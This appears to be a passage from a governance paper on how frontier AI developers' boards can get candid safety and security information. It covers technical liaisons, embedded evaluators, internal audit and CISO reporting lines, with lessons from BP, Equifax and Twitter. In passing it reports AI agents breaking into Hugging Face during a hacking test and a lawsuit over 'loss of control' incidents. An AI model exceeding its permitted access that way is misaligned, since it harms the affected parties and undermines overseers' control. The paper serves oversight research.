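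The researchers also asked 33 other CISOs what share of their profession filters board reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. The median answer was 40%, and only one respondent said zero. Just 2% of those invited replied, so the 40% figure is a rough impression from a small group that may have had strong feelings on the subject. Even 20% would be a serious problem for directors who believe filtering is rare.

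Interviewees said that directors with security experience ask for the underlying measurements and can sometimes notice when an answer avoids the main problem. They can also judge whether the company has the right chief information security officer. Some experts stressed that this takes experience in security itself, because running a company's computer systems is a different discipline that often conflicts with security.

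In a random sample of 1,000 companies from the Russell 3000, using filings from around 2019, only 14.7% disclosed a director with cybersecurity or related skills. Candidates are scarce, and some boards did not want to give a seat to someone who might contribute little else. Lowry and colleagues think a deeper reason is that directors without expertise believe they already oversee security well. One such director brought the company's CISO to the interview and said an expert director would not improve oversight, but the CISO immediately disagreed.

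This confidence makes the problem hard to fix with the threat of lawsuits, because directors would respond by doing more of what they already consider good practice. It also limits how much consultants can help, because a board that cannot judge its CISO may not be able to judge a consultant's work or know what to hire one for.

There are reasonable arguments against appointing expert directors. Harvard Business Review (2026) argues that adding cybersecurity experts to boards is the wrong use of time and effort, and quotes a technically trained director who struggles to keep up with AI and security. Gesser and colleagues warn that other directors may defer to a designated AI expert and stop learning. A CISO told the researchers that expert directors can get too involved and take up the security team's time.

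These arguments are mostly about how to use an expert. A board that defers to one knowledgeable director is still better off than one that defers to the executive it supervises. Gesser and colleagues also accept that AI is so fundamental to a very small share of companies that their boards need an expert, and frontier developers surely belong in that group.

The interviews cannot show that expert directors prevent breaches. Nobody knows whether the independent review stopped an attack, and the sample is not representative because the researchers found many interviewees through other interviewees. But the interviews are much better evidence of whether directors can challenge what they hear than the statistical studies, which have no data on conversations.

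### What a committee may lose when executives leave

Expertise helps directors question executives. Whether executives should sit on the committee is a separate question, and the best evidence on it is about boards in general. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021) studied committees made up entirely of outside directors in *Death by committee?*. These committees held 25% of all director meetings in 1996 and 45% by 2010, partly because regulators responded to corporate scandals by demanding independent committees.

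Their argument starts from a 1997 theory by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). An executive who belongs to a committee shares its formal authority and so has a reason to inform the other members. An executive who attends as a guest has no vote and can influence the outcome only through what the members hear, so withholding or shaping information becomes the guest's main source of power.

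To test this, Adams and colleagues used outside directors' purchases of shares in their own companies to measure how much the directors knew. When a well-informed director buys shares, other investors should take it as good news. The researchers found that as more meetings moved into outsider-only committees, share prices responded less to these purchases, and the purchases performed worse over the following months. Outside directors seemed to know less about their companies, even though they were spending more of their time in committees.

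Decisions also seem to have suffered. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of meetings held by such committees went with a 0.72% weaker share price response when the company announced an acquisition. Committee work was also linked to lower Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets. For an increase in committee work like the one around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Tobin's q was 2.49% lower when the researchers counted meetings and 0.45% lower when they counted the committees' stated responsibilities. The difference between these figures is a reason for some caution about the size of the effect. Companies' reasons for using more committees could also explain part of the effect.

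OpenAI made almost exactly this change in September 2024, when Altman and the technical leaders left the SSC and management began briefing it from outside. According to the theory, leaving the committee would have given them a reason to tell it less, even if they were just as honest as before and saw the risks the same way. Inviting them to more meetings would not remove that reason, because they still would not be members.

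OpenAI may still have been right not to keep executives on the committee. Share prices leave out much of the harm that a safety committee exists to prevent, and Adams and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to accept somewhat lower company values in exchange for fewer corporate failures. Executives with votes could also have blocked the delays that Kolter described. Independence is probably worth the lost information for a committee whose main power is stopping a launch, provided that it can get some of that information elsewhere.

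### Stolen weights and missed test results

A study like those on breaches could hardly show whether board committees reduce thefts of model weights. Suppose ten frontier developers operate for five years, and five of them have a committee that cuts the annual risk of theft from 10% to 5%. On average, the developers without committees would suffer 2.5 thefts in total, and those with committees would suffer 1.25. But about one time in three, the developers with committees would suffer at least as many thefts as the others. This calculation assumes that every theft is discovered and disclosed.

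Recorded thefts of model weights would not show whether a board committee had improved security, because some thefts would go unnoticed. Many of the breaches in existing studies became public because laws require companies to tell people when they lose their personal data. Model weights contain no customer list, and SB 53 requires companies to report few thefts of them. A committee that improved detection might therefore give its company a worse record than a competitor that failed to notice its own thefts.

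Frontier developers also face different attackers. Any link between technically educated boards and fewer attacks appeared in attacks that exploit human mistakes, with no clear link for malicious software. Better security habits would still help a frontier developer, because state hackers also send phishing emails. But these hackers can switch methods when one fails, so good habits would probably protect a developer less against them than against ordinary criminals.

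Safety testing has the same counting problem. If a committee makes testers try harder, they should find more dangerous capabilities, at least at first, and a director who judged the company by the number of alarming results would conclude that the committee was doing harm. Later events also don't reliably expose a bad test. A hospital that loses patient records will probably hear about it, but a model can have a dangerous capability for months without anyone using it.

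The interviews with directors and CISOs apply better to frontier AI developers, because the difficulty they describe comes from directors' lack of knowledge and doesn't depend on how often disasters happen. That difficulty may well be greater for safety tests. Directors can compare a security programme with widely used standards, whereas methods for testing AI models change every few months, so executives have even more freedom to define what counts as good testing. On this evidence, the SSC should be better able than Anthropic's committee to ask the second and third questions.

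Instead of waiting for real thefts, a board could test whether its committee is working by having an outside team try to copy the model weights without warning the security staff. The team knows how many attempts it made, so the company can tell worse detection from fewer attacks. If the staff caught 15 of 50 attempts one year and 30 of 50 the next, directors would have clear evidence of progress, though a hired team may be easier to catch than a foreign intelligence service. The committee could check safety testing the same way, by having someone give the testers a model with a known dangerous ability and seeing whether the result reaches the committee.

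## Would technical staff working for the committee narrow the gap?

Someone has to arrange tests like these without warning the people whose work they check. Part-time directors can rarely do this themselves, but a technical liaison could. A liaison is a technically trained person who works for the board committee, not for management, and gathers, checks and explains technical information for it. No frontier developer seems to have announced that it employs one, so the case for liaisons rests on reasoning, on what outside evaluators have found with similar access, and on precedents from other industries, of which BP is the closest.

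### Four sources of technical judgement

A committee could rely on an expert director, hire permanent staff, retain an outside adviser, or have an evaluation organisation place researchers inside the company and report to the committee. The table shows how each arrangement would work if the committee designed it for its own use. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano already serve as expert directors at OpenAI. The other three arrangements are proposals.

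| | Who appoints, pays and dismisses them | What they may read | Whom they tell first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert director | Whoever elects the board appoints and removes them; the company pays a fee | Anything the board can demand, in the time they have | The other directors |
| Permanent staff | The committee, from a budget that management cannot cut | All records, including model designs and internal messages | The committee's chair |
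| Retained adviser | The committee, under a contract it can decline to renew | The records that the contract covers | The committee |
| Embedded evaluators | The committee chooses and pays the organisation, which employs the researchers | Most records, except secrets that could help the organisation's other clients | The committee, then the public |

The company pays the staff in every case, so their independence depends on who sets their pay and who can dismiss them. If the head of research decided a liaison's bonus, the liaison would have a reason to leave a doubtful test out of the briefing. Since 2002, American law has let the audit committees of listed companies hire their own advisers and has required the companies to pay for them. A board could pass a resolution giving its safety committee the same right. Three permanent staff might cost a few million dollars a year, very little compared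 with what a frontier developer spends on computing.

Permanent staff would probably learn the most, because they could follow a test from month to month and notice when somebody changed it. They would also be the easiest for management to win over, because they would socialize with the engineers whose work they question, and some would hope to join the engineers' team. Fixed terms and a ban on owning company shares would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for outside auditors who move to or from a developer, and the same rule would suit the committee's staff.

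An outside adviser with other clients can risk being blunt, but usually examines only what the contract covers. Evaluators have the skills to repeat a difficult test and know how several developers work, but companies show them less because of that knowledge. A committee could reasonably start with two or three staff of its own and hire evaluators when a result needs checking.

### Should the experts be directors?

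*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes putting expertise on the board itself, by having states amend corporate law to require a board committee on AI safety at every AI start-up. Fan and Nguyen studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and concluded that the companies' unusual structures had not prevented ordinary board conflicts. The committee would consist of three independent directors, all AI safety experts from universities, AI labs or the private sector. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require periodic audits. Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's would qualify today, because each includes directors who are not AI specialists.

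The proposal is modelled on the three committees that listed companies have for audit, pay and nominations. Fan and Nguyen admit that their rule would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies it. OpenAI could easily afford the expense, but a company with ten employees would struggle to find three such directors, so a revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53 would improve the proposal. A milder law could make developers disclose who on their board understands safety tests, much as the federal regulation that Fan and Nguyen cite requires companies to disclose whether they have the three committees.

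The bigger weakness is how the committee would get its information. Fan and Nguyen expect it to rely on "in-house and outside experts" but don't say who would employ the in-house ones. If they work for management, three excellent directors would understand the information much better but would still be relying on what executives send them.

Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, make the case against a designated expert. Besides the risk that other directors will defer to the expert, they point out that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the qualifications to serve on a public company's board. Those who do often have investments in AI companies or commercial ties to suppliers. Appointing one can also prompt people to ask why the board has no specialist in, say, political or environmental risk. Under Fan and Nguyen's rule, six frontier developers would need a total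 of 18 independent experts, so the shortage is a real problem. But the lawyers don't think any of this should stop a company from appointing a suitable candidate if it finds one.

Their alternative is for directors to educate themselves and get regular reports from management, with help from outside advisers. This is sensible for a retailer that uses AI to plan deliveries, but at a frontier developer, management's reports are what the committee needs to check. The advice about outside help is more useful. Delaware's protection for good-faith reliance also covers outside experts, so directors who acted on an adviser's findings would be about as safe from liability as directors who accepted an executive's summary.

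A liaison could create the same deference that the lawyers fear from an expert director. A committee that used to take the security chief's word might start taking the liaison's. To prevent this, the liaison should give directors evidence and questions instead of a verdict, and executives should answer in the same meeting. The committee could also pay an outsider once a year to recheck one of the liaison's conclusions, chosen at random.

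### A release decision, starting from the logs

Suppose executives want to release a model in three weeks. In their paper for the committee, they report that the model solved 6 of 40 hacking tasks, far below the company's threshold of 20. These figures are all invented.

The liaison starts with the records behind the paper. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, received a good set of documents when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal review by the company's stress-testing team, and staff answered questions in writing and in interviews. For a release, the liaison would add the log of every test run, the exact version of the model the testers used, and the instructions and tools they gave it.

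The logs show that nine of the 34 failures occurred because the test software crashed or the run hit its time limit, and five because the model refused the task. In the other 20, the model made a proper attempt and failed. If it could complete all 14 tasks that were cut short or refused, it would reach the threshold exactly, so the records do not support "far below". The liaison also notices that the testers used a version from four weeks earlier.

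At the liaison's request, the testers rerun the 34 unsolved tasks on the release version, with its refusals removed and ten attempts at each task. The model solves eight of the 14 spoiled tasks and three of the other 20, which raises its total to 17. The executives' statement is still true, but the margin has shrunk from 14 tasks to three.

The head of testing then gets two days to correct factual errors in the liaison's note. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of reply for audits, provided that the company cannot influence the conclusions. In this case the head of testing objects that the company set its threshold for single attempts, so a score from ten attempts is not comparable. It is a fair objection, and the liaison attaches it to the note. The committee now has a real disagreement in front of it, and directors can ask about it without reading a single log:

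- What danger was the threshold meant to mark, and would an attacker stop after one attempt?
- Which safeguards would the company need if the model solved three more tasks, and when could they be ready?
- Who decided to count crashed runs as failures, and did earlier models get the same treatment?

The directors might still approve the release, perhaps with stronger safeguards. They would at least know how close the decision was.

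METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows what this sort of reading can find. Reviewers examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about the danger of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 automated AI research. They had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of flaws in a staff survey. Although the conclusion could still have been right, a board that had read only the report would have thought the evidence was stronger than it was. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

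That review appeared on 8 May, about three months after the date on the report. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August 2026 report on 20 October and 5 November. A committee cannot hold every launch for two or three months, and executives would be right to complain if it tried. A liaison inside the company can read the logs during testing, when a crashed run is easiest to repeat. In the example, the extra runs fit into the three weeks the company already had. Launches would still be delayed sometimes, mainly when the liaison finds a problem.

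Executives who know that a liaison will read everything may also write less down. Those at OpenAI have another reason to be careful, because documents can become evidence in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November over 80 incidents that the state says showed a "loss of control".

The committee can protect some records better than others. Software produces test logs automatically, and directors can refuse to count any test without a log. Messages in which staff share doubts are harder to protect, because staff would probably raise some of those doubts by phone instead. This is a real drawback of the arrangement, and the liaison would have to make up for it by talking to people.

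### Who can reach the model weights?

To take another invented example, directors in a security review might read in the paper that 60 people can reach the model weights and that nobody has copied them. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* describes two measures that the SSC recommended in 2024: dividing up information inside the company and adding staff to round-the-clock security teams. The liaison could start by checking whether these measures work at night and everywhere the weights are kept.

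The first task is to find the copies. The official inventory lists three, but a scan of the company's storage turns up five. Engineers left one behind after a test, and another is stored with a cloud provider. The security team keeps access logs for only three of the five locations, so it can support the claim that "nobody has copied them" only for those three.

The liaison then counts the people who can open the files. The list names 60 employees who have permission. Automated accounts can also open the files, and 140 engineers can look up the passwords for those accounts. Thirty of these engineers are already on the list, so the total is 60 + 140 − 30, or 170 people.

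The next step is to estimate how long a thief would need to copy the weights. If they take up two terabytes and data can leave the network at 100 megabytes a second, copying them would take about five and a half hours. A thief who started at midnight would finish before the day shift arrived. If transfers were limited to one megabyte a second, the same theft would take 23 days.

The committee can now ask the security chief how long the team would take to notice a large transfer at three in the morning, why any system holding the weights needs a fast connection to the outside, and how many of the 170 people could lose their access this month. It could also hire a team to try to copy a dummy file from the two unlogged locations.

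The committee should be kept informed even though a foreign intelligence service could recruit the liaison and a report listing unprotected copies of the weights would be very useful to a thief. The liaison can do the whole review from access lists and logs on a company computer, without permission to open the weights, so the number of people with that permission stays at 170. Directors can read the locations of the unprotected copies on a screen in the meeting, while the minutes record only how many there are.

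### Do the new embedded evaluators report to directors?

Outside evaluators have usually had much less than this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe limited model access, information and time as common problems, and note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. After the Hugging Face breach, the outside investigators had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete.

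The breach led AI companies to make bigger commitments. On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised that their companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined them in signing a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI named four assessors in November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo Research, the OpenAI assessor that has published the most detail.

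| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company computers and office space | Six people, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on risk | OpenAI approves the staff in advance; Apollo can ask for others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
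| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms for Anthropic, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes Apollo at length, gives most of those for OpenAI. Neither mentions a reporting line to directors. However, OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for oversight and disputes, which might involve the SSC, and directors can read what the evaluators publish. Goodfire, an OpenAI assessor that studies the inner workings of models, gives its findings primarily to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and also mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying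 Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

OpenAI's programme has disappointed many safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It deserves some credit for allowing reports that it cannot suppress just because they are unfavourable. But a committee that relied on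 these assessors would depend on management's choice of whom they met.

Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company concedes the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners. Anthropic requires evaluators at the top level to be financially independent of the company, which removes one source of pressure. But the company can still choose another evaluator next year, unless the board committee takes over that power.

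Most of the restrictions exist to keep secrets from the public and competitors, not from a board committee. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards and executives receive the full audit report while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. Developers could adopt this recommendation without changing anything else in their contracts. Ideally, they would also require that the committee get the report on the same day as management.

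The change would matter most for what OpenAI employees tell Apollo in conversation. Apollo can publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In a confidential report to directors, Apollo could include an unconfirmed concern and label it as unconfirmed.

The committee would still need its own staff for some subjects. Anthropic does not share its model architecture with METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, although it says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. This caution is reasonable, but architecture can affect how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, as it reportedly did with OpenAI's Astra. A liaison with no other clients could read the design and tell directors whether monitoring would get harder.

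Employees also need to know that they may talk to the committee's technical liaison. After the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR, his former colleagues at OpenAI will want written permission before they show a liaison anything sensitive. The committee should issue it, because a manager who gave permission could withdraw it at an awkward moment.

### BP's independent expert

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. BP's board had a committee that monitored safety, but the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, found that no director had a background in refinery operations or process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks). The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* also records that executives told the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by another 25%, despite three major accidents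 there the year before.

BP then paid for an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. In its January 2007 report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007), the panel found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for a sign that its refineries were safe from large accidents, as CBS News reported. Fewer workers were slipping and falling, but that is weak evidence that a tower won't overflow. A frontier developer would make a similar mistake if it took a low rate of user complaints as evidence that its model could not help with an attack.

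One of the panel's ten recommendations was that an independent monitor report to BP's board every year for at least five years. According to Chemical Processing, the board was also to publish an annual account of progress. BP (2007) announced in May that its board had appointed L. Duane Wilson, a member of the panel, as the monitor. *Refinery safety watchdog for oil giant* (BreakingNews.ie) describes him as a retired vice-president of the oil company ConocoPhillips. Wilson's role was very close to that of a technical liaison, because he knew the industry, came from outside BP, and reported to the board instead of the head of refining.

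On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months.

Wilson's job was to monitor how BP carried out the panel's recommendations at its five American refineries. The panel had studied only those refineries, so drilling was outside his remit. The disaster is therefore no evidence that he did his work badly, but it does show that a board can have a safety committee and a well-qualified independent expert and still have no independent view of another dangerous part of its business. Having an expert report to them may even have made directors feel safer than they should have, though nobody has shown that it did.

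It is harder to establish how much Wilson achieved within refining. BP began tracking overdue inspections, fires and leaks of dangerous material, and told the CSB that its board committee reviewed the figures, which BP published quarterly. It also added several directors with relevant experience and used an independent refinery expert to advise the committee. In 2016 the CSB accepted these steps as meeting the intent of its recommendation for a director with refinery expertise. This is decent evidence that directors got better information, but it doesn't show that accidents fell. The panel's other recommendations changed the refineries at the same time, so nobody could separate their effect from Wilson's. In October 2009, two and a half years after Wilson's appointment, the American workplace safety regulator proposed fines of $87 million, mostly because it believed that BP had not corrected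 hazards at Texas City as promised.

Even a drilling expert with the same job might not have prevented the blowout. An annual report could have warned directors about weak controls over wells in general, but the crew and engineers made several of the critical decisions within days or hours. After the disaster, BP created a central safety unit, which it described to Congress in 2011, to check safety-critical decisions as people made them, independently of the business line. A liaison who sees a developer's test logs once a year would have the same limitation as Wilson, so the walk-through above has the liaison read them during testing.

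The new evaluators have narrow remits. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single reinforcement learning run, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one Anthropic Risk Report. Both tasks are worth doing, but the Hugging Face breach began in a hacking test, and Anthropic's filters failed on platforms for contractors, where few people would have thought to send a reviewer. A committee could reserve some of its liaison's time, perhaps a day a week, for areas of the company that neither the directors nor the executives have asked about.

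## Who should report to the board, and by what route?

A technical liaison can only read records that employees keep and hear concerns that employees are willing to share. The most important of them are the chief information security officer (CISO) and the head of safety testing. Some companies also have a chief risk officer, who oversees all types of risk. Any employee may notice a problem that senior staff have missed. Management normally hires these people, sets their pay and can dismiss them, so a committee that wants candid reports has to decide how much of that power to take over.

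### The three-lines model

Many listed companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three-lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends it to AI companies. The table shows one way to apply it.

| Line | Job | Who might do it at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Runs the risk and is responsible for controlling it | Research, product and infrastructure teams |
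| Second | Advises those teams, monitors them and challenges their decisions | Chief risk officer, safety testers, security monitoring staff |
| Third | Audits everyone above and reports to the board | Internal audit |

The CISO fits more than one row, because security teams often build a protection and then report on whether it works. The head of safety testing has a similar problem if they report to the head of research, because testers would then be judging their superior's model.

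Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments and also receives reports that somebody has broken the policy governing them, so the same person takes risks and monitors them. By March 2025, Anthropic had also set up an executive risk council to oversee its security programmes, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The council may be good at challenging security staff, but executives sponsor it, so it does not give directors a separate source of information.

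As Schuett explains, the chief risk officer describes the level of risk to the board, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that description. For example, the risk officer might report that a model is unlikely to cross the company's threshold for hacking, and the auditor might report that this estimate left out every test that crashed.

### What internal auditors could check

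Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that internal auditors could narrow the information gap because they work inside the company but answer to the board, usually through its audit committee. They can see secrets that a developer would hesitate to show outsiders.

For safety tests, they would first examine the choice of what to test, perhaps by comparing the developer's tests with those of competitors. They could also attend the meetings where staff interpret the results, and object when researchers who want to release a model explain away a bad result. For security, they could hire an outside team to attack the company's systems. They could also interview staff and read internal documents to find out whether executives had followed the safety framework. A pause would be very expensive, so executives have a strong reason to conclude that their safeguards are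 good enough.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher profits. One study found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. Most of this evidence is correlational, and well-run companies probably have both better auditors and fewer problems. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of internal audit on safety at a frontier developer.

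Schuett also admits three limits. First, audits cause friction and delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. Second, executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Third, the results depend on the auditors, but few people know both auditing and AI, and there is no established method for auditing a frontier developer's safety practices.

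The shortage of qualified people is probably the hardest of these to fix, but some important checks need little knowledge of machine learning. An ordinary auditor could check whether promised filters are running on every platform, or whether monitors cover every hacking test. These checks would have addressed the lapse on Anthropic's contractor platforms and one of the failures before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Judging whether testers tried hard enough could wait until the auditors had hired a specialist.

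No frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function when Schuett wrote, though Microsoft's auditors now cover its safety framework. Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require companies to have an internal audit function.

### Who should be the security chief's boss?

CISOs most often report to the chief information officer (CIO). *Only 1 in 7 security chiefs report to the CEO* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) describes a global survey in which 63% of CISOs reported to the CIO, 14% to the chief executive and 7% to the board. A later source, *No. 12* of the newsletter Material Incidents, covers 432 American annual reports that named the CISO's superior. The CIO was again the most common, and 31% of the CISOs reported to a chief executive, chief risk officer or chief technology officer. *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (IANS Research,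 2025) lists five common positions for the CISO and concludes that none is standard.

The usual objection to having the CISO report to the CIO is that a CIO has to deliver systems on time and within budget, and security can get in the way of both. Fortune (2024) adds that the CISO is responsible for security across all of a company's technology, while the CIO may run only part of it, a mismatch that one specialist says creates "unhealthy tension". At a frontier developer, the conflict is more likely to be with a head of research or technology chief who wants fast access to model weights.

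Anthropic hired its CISO, Vitaly Gudanets, from Netflix in 2025, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). It is unclear whom he reports to. The technology chief, Rahul Patil, then reported to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. If Gudanets reports to Patil, a warning about the engineering teams has to go through the person who runs them. Gudanets might know Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who is now Anthropic's lead independent director, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes. That could help in an emergency, but a CISO's access to directors should not depend on having worked at the same company.

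There is only weak evidence that security depends on whom the CISO reports to. An industry survey in 2014 found less downtime and smaller financial losses at organisations where the CISO did not report to the CIO. But the respondents supplied their own figures, and companies that care more about security may give the CISO a more senior position. Companies that hired CISOs between 2010 and 2014 tended to put them under the chief executive if the post was new and under the CIO if it already existed. A senior position may therefore reflect recent alarm about security, which could reduce losses whoever the CISO reported to.

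### How Equifax separated security from technology

The security chief at Equifax, an American credit bureau, did not report to the CIO, yet in 2017 the company suffered one of the best-known breaches of personal data. Hackers stole information about roughly 148 million people through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free software package. The flaw became public on 7 March, and two days later Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 people, telling them to install the fix within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the system that handled consumers' complaints about their credit files. The hackers got in that May and stayed for 76 days.

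In December 2018 the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published a report that partly blamed the Equifax breach on the company's structure. The security chief reported to the chief legal officer, an arrangement that began after a dispute between earlier heads of security and technology. Security staff wrote the rules for installing fixes, the chief information officer's staff had to follow them, and only the chief executive was in charge of both groups. The security chief was not on the senior leadership team. After the breach, Equifax hired a chief information security officer who reported to the chief executive.

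A CISO who doesn't report to the technology chief still needs authority over the technology staff. Equifax's security staff sent the right warning, but they could not make the technology staff act on it and did not find out in time that nobody had. A frontier developer could repeat this mistake if its CISO reported only to directors and had no authority over the engineers who control access to the weights.

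Equifax's internal auditors found the problem behind its 2017 data breach two years before it happened. Their 2015 audit counted more than 8,500 overdue security fixes, but the company never did a follow-up audit, according to a 2019 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A committee that receives an audit finding should set a date to check that managers have dealt with it.

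### Risk officers at American banks

The best statistical evidence on the standing of people who monitor risk comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied 72 large listed American bank holding companies, which held about 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people, and earned more relative to the chief executive. The index also measured how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

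Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating performance and better share performance during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

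The index combines the risk officer's standing with the quality of the committee, so it can't show which matters more. Caution may also lead a bank both to pay its risk officer well and to avoid bad loans. Still, comparing the risk officer's pay with the chief executive's is a clever measure of standing, because pay is harder to fake than a title. A frontier developer's board could likewise compare the pay of its head of safety testing with that of its head of product.

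Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012) that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This is some of the most relevant evidence for a safety committee, though, like the earlier evidence, it doesn't establish cause and effect. Banks also have decades of data on bad loans, whereas a developer's head of testing has to persuade executives to take seriously harms that may never have happened.

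### Twitter's charts and New York's written report

Twitter's dispute with its former head of security, Peiter Zatko, shows why the wording of a report matters as much as who delivers it. Zatko joined the company in late 2020 and reported to the chief executive. Twitter dismissed him in January 2022. In a whistleblower complaint that became public that August, he alleged that executives had told him to give the board his first findings orally instead of in a detailed written report, and to present selected data that suggested progress. He also alleged that they had an outside consultant's report edited to hide problems.

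According to Zatko's complaint, a December 2021 presentation to the board's risk committee included a chart showing that 92% of employees' computers had security software, but omitted that the software had found a third of those computers insecure. Another chart suggested that the number of people with excessive access had fallen, but it counted only the few hundred with the most powerful access. Zatko alleged that thousands of people had broad access to important systems and that their number had grown slightly.

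Twitter replied that it had dismissed Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and called his account a "false narrative" that was full of inaccuracies and lacked important context. He had an obvious grievance, and the published complaint does not establish who was right about the executives' intentions. But directors can still learn from the charts, because each could have misled the board even if its numbers were accurate and nobody meant to deceive.

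New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies would have given Zatko a stronger right to put his findings in writing. The rule applies to banks, insurers and other firms that the state's Department of Financial Services licenses, and does not cover Twitter or the frontier developers as such. A covered company's CISO must report in writing to the board or an equivalent body at least once a year on material risks, the security programme's overall effectiveness, serious incidents and plans for fixing major weaknesses. Amendments adopted in November 2023 also require the CISO to report important problems promptly to the board or a senior officer between annual reports.

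The board must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, but may use advisers. The chief executive and the CISO both sign an annual notice to the regulator, either certifying that the company materially complied with the rule or acknowledging that it did not. This gives both of them a personal reason to take the report seriously. However, the rule does not specify who should manage the CISO, prohibit executives from editing the report, or require private meetings between the CISO and directors. A developer that copied the rule would get a written report every year, but an executive could still have chosen which data it included.

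### Pay, editing, private meetings and deadlines

A reporting line covers both employment and access, and internal auditors often have a separate route for each. They report to the board on their work and to a senior executive on matters such as holidays and expenses. The table adapts this arrangement for a frontier developer. Its middle column would suit a CISO, a head of safety testing or a chief risk officer.

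| | Ordinary line through management | Management line with rights of access | Head of internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and dismissal | The person's boss decides | The chief executive decides, but the committee must agree | The committee decides |
| Editing of reports | Executives can rewrite them | Executives can correct facts and attach a reply | Auditors write them; managers attach a reply |
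| Meetings without executives | Only if somebody arranges one | At every regular committee meeting | At every regular committee meeting |
| Urgent events | The boss decides whether to tell directors | The person must tell the committee by a deadline | The person must tell the committee if managers obstruct an audit |

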